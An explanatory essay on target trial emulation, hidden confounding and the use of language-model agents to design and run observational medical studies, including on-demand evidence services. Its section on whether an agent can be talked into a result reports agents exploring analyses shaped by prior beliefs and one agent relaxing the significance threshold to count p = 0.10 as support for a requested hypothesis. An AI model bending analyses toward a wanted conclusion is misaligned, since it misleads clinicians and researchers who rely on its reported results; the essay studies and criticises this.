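### Writing the trial before looking at the data

Target trial emulation starts with a causal question instead of a dataset. As *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes it, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitate that trial with existing records. The table gives a simplified version for hormone therapy, based on Hernán and colleagues' 2008 reanalysis of the Nurses' Health Study.

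| Part of the protocol | The trial one would have run | The imitation in the nurses' data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women past menopause, without heart disease and not taking hormones | The same, judged from earlier questionnaires |
| Treatments | Start combined hormones now, or do not | Women who started and women who did not |
| Assignment | By chance | By the women and their doctors, with adjustment for recorded differences |
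| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The time of starting, or the same point for non-starters |
| Outcome | Heart attack or death from coronary disease | The same |
| Comparison | Everyone as assigned, even if they later stop | All starters against all non-starters, even if they later change |
| Analysis | Compare how often the outcome occurs over time | The same, after adjustment |

Hernán and colleagues treated the nurses' data as a series of trials. A woman who had not started hormones in one trial could be counted as starting them in a later one. This design captures early heart attacks that the original analysis tended to miss. When they used it, most of the hormones' apparent protection disappeared.

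The observational study that the Women's Health Initiative ran alongside its trials also made hormones look protective at first. In *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) attribute this to selective enrolment, in which women who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting hormones were less likely to join the study as users.

In an emulation, each person becomes eligible, enters a treatment group and starts follow-up at the same moment. This prevents immortal time bias because nothing that happens later can determine the person's group. In the earlier example of the useless drug, an emulation would start with the 900 patients still alive when doctors give out the drug, and the false benefit would disappear.

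The same emulation can still fail because of a hidden confounder. Suppose 500 of the 900 survivors are fit, with a 4% risk of dying, and the other 400 are frail, with a 20% risk. Doctors prefer to give the useless drug to fit patients.

| | Fit patients | Frail patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 300 | 150 | 12 + 30 = 42 of 450 (9.3%) |
| Not given the drug | 200 | 250 | 8 + 50 = 58 of 450 (12.9%) |

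The drug appears to reduce deaths by more than a quarter, even though the timing is perfect. Adjusting for fitness solves the problem if the records include it, but a better protocol can't supply the data if they don't. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

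### Models as co-pilots for study design

Researchers have known about these flaws for decades but still make them, partly because recognising them in a particular study takes knowledge of both medicine and statistics. Alaa, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies*, proposed that a language model could fill the gap by questioning researchers about their design before they begin. They illustrated the idea with GPT-4 and three topics:

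- **Hormones and heart disease.** With carefully chosen prompts, GPT-4 reasoned soundly about which women to compare.
- **Statins and cancer.** GPT-4 received the full text of a study that had found less cancer among statin users. Asked to check for immortal time bias, it identified the definition of statin use as a likely source.
- **Paxlovid and COVID-19.** GPT-4 saw a graph in which treated and untreated patients diverged from day zero, before the drug could have worked. Told how to look for residual confounding, it suspected some. It also saw a graph from a randomised trial, which the prompt wrongly called observational, and recognised the trial from its placebo group.

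Without cues about what to look for, GPT-4 usually gave generic answers. This seriously limits its use as a co-pilot, because a researcher who knows to ask about immortal time bias has already done much of the work of finding the flaw. Critics had described the flaws in the hormone and statin studies in print years earlier, so GPT-4 may have been repeating criticisms from its training data. Alaa and colleagues presented these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often a model would catch a flaw or report one that wasn't there.

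Others have since built such tools. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes CATE-B, which draws causal diagrams and chooses which variables to adjust for, and ORCA, which connects a language model to standard software for estimating effects. The benchmark scores the choice of method separately from the calculation, which is useful because an agent can correctly calculate the wrong quantity.

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) reports tests of a more complete system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced estimates unrelated to the true effects when given only a prompt, but recovered the true effects in nine of ten datasets when it had the system's analysis tools. In a separate test on 231 simulated datasets, an AI critic rated 192 of the estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory, and the satisfactory ones were clearly more accurate.

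The 231 datasets came from a 2016 competition whose designers included every confounder in the data. The system therefore never had to recognise when a hidden confounder made a question unanswerable. Several models failed to recognise this in the tests by Leban and colleagues, even when the confounder was mentioned in the story.

### Agents that work with hospital records

A study of real patients begins with deciding which patients to include, which is difficult in a hospital database with hundreds of tables. A prescription and the dose given may be recorded in different tables with different dates, and using the wrong date can shift the start of follow-up. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualTrialHarness*, built a system at the Mayo Clinic that turns a written protocol into code. The system gives the language model the hospital's own rules for such choices at the step where they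 apply.

The system was tested on 24 protocols in artificial databases. A run counted as correct only if all five required outputs, including the list of eligible patients, matched a reference. After one clarification of the protocol, the system succeeded in 137 of 144 runs on the three complex databases (95.1%). When the model had to search for the same rules itself, it succeeded in 87 runs (60.4%), and without the rules it never succeeded.

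Li and colleagues also compared their system with adapted versions of two others on the largest database, with 48 runs each.

| System | Program ran without failing | All outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow (adapted) | 41 | 1 |
| EmulatRx (adapted) | 23 | 0 |

The developers of one system adapted the systems it was compared with, so the ranking deserves some caution. The gap between the two columns is more informative because it shows that code can run smoothly and still select the wrong patients. In 23 of HealthFlow's runs, the program finished but selected no patients. Wrong start dates would be harder to notice than an empty list.

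Other tests have similar answer keys. *FastOMOP* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.84 to 0.94 for agents that query American and British patient records. *ProCARE* (2026) scores whether an agent's code runs and whether each claim in its report can be traced to a result. An agent could pass all these tests and still report that a useless drug saves lives, because selecting the right patients and reporting the numbers accurately do not remove confounding.

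### Can an agent be talked into a result?

An AI agent can run a hundred analyses and choose which to report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents different prior beliefs and found that the agents explored different sets of analyses. Many of the final reports passed a review of their methods. A reviewer who sees only the final analysis can't tell how many others the agent tried, and so can't properly correct for multiple testing.

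*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a more reassuring result about the estimates. Researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible analysis that most closely matched a hypothesis predicting a negative effect. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both changes could be due to chance. With 20 runs per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the estimates. The instruction had more influence on the first agent's conclusions. In one run, that agent relaxed the usual significance threshold and counted a p-value of 0.10 as support for the hypothesis.

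Errors also occur without any pressure. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents can make subtle mistakes even when the hypothesis to test is well defined.

### Checking agents against trials

The most convincing test would have agents estimate the effects of real treatments from patient records and then compare the estimates with randomised trials. None of the 2026 tests described above does this. In *TrialCalibre*, Habibdoust and Song (2026) propose a set of agents that would first imitate a completed trial, measure how far their result was from the trial's, and use that error to correct a second study of a new question. So far this is only a concept. The correction would assume that the same confounding affects both questions, which might not hold if doctors prescribe the drug for different reasons.

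Such a test has to prevent agents from recalling or looking up the answer. A model that remembers the Women's Health Initiative could keep changing its analysis until hormones stopped looking protective. The Swedish registry study suggests a solution, because its researchers set up their analysis to be compared with a trial that had not yet reported. Agents could do the same for dozens of trials in progress. Those trials would need to include treatments that turn out not to work. Otherwise, an agent that always found a benefit could score well.

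### A new study for each clinical question

Some companies already sell observational studies on demand. The best documented is Atropos Health, whose ChatRWD tool turns a clinician's question into a study of patient records. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH24* reports that this took an average of 5.23 minutes in testing, using a network of more than 300 million anonymous records. On-demand studies are attractive for patients whom trials exclude, such as people with several diseases, because there may be no published study to consult.

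In one evaluation, physicians rated how ChatRWD, the literature search tool OpenEvidence and three general chatbots from 2024 answered 50 clinical questions. Atropos Health, the company that makes ChatRWD, reported that ChatRWD gave the best answer to 60% of the questions, but that the physicians considered only 44% of its answers trustworthy enough to inform practice.

In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) tested Atropos's library of completed studies, now called Alexandria, on 2,972 questions. All five authors work at the company. A language model judged whether the retrieved material directly answered the question and whether the answer stuck to that material.

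| Source | Answers that met all the criteria |
|---|---|
| Alexandria | 50.1% |
| System, a literature search tool | 44.6% |
| Perplexity, limited to academic sources (1,739 questions) | 21.3% |

None of the criteria concerns bias. A study comparing current hormone users with never-users would pass if it matched the question and the answer reported it faithfully. The test may also favour Alexandria, because the questions came from Atropos customers and the library consists of studies done for earlier customers. Some of those studies may have been written to answer the same questions.

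Pennic (2026), in *Atropos Health Launches Alexandria*, reports that the library held more than 33 million findings in April 2026 and that the company planned to reach two billion by the end of the year. If only a tenth of those two billion findings were tests of associations that don't exist, the 5% threshold would produce 10 million false alarms. The real number depends on how many such tests there are and what correction the company applies. Confounding is probably the larger problem, because with hundreds of millions of patient records, even a slight difference between treated and untreated patients can be statistically significant.

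### Do weak papers mislead later models?

Spick and colleagues warn that models trained on the scientific literature "will propagate false science" as weak papers accumulate. This is a prediction, and they did not test any model. There is good evidence for some of the steps it depends on. Many weak papers exist, and other researchers cite them. Maupin and colleagues found that the three simple papers on vitamin D and depression had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the analysis that explained the link away. The worry is also plausible because Feng and colleagues found that models recognise causal relations better when those relations occur often in the training data.

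We lack evidence that the new formulaic papers have made any model's answers worse. Developers may filter them out of training data, and a model may also learn from criticism of them. Comparing an old model with a new one wouldn't isolate the papers' effect, because the two would differ in many other ways. Researchers could instead train two small models on the same text, add the papers for only one, and then ask both about associations that better studies have explained away.

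Weak papers can also reach users through tools that search the literature, even if the model wasn't trained on them. GPT-5's answers in Wang and Chen's test depended heavily on which abstracts it received, so a search that returns three papers linking vitamin D to depression and misses the correction could easily produce a misleading answer. Services that run studies on demand are designed to reuse them. Atropos Health says in *Patient-matched evidence, delivered where decisions happen* that its experts conduct and review new studies, and that those meeting its criteria may join the library used to answer later questions. A confounded result that passes the review could then serve as evidence for every clinician who asks a similar question.
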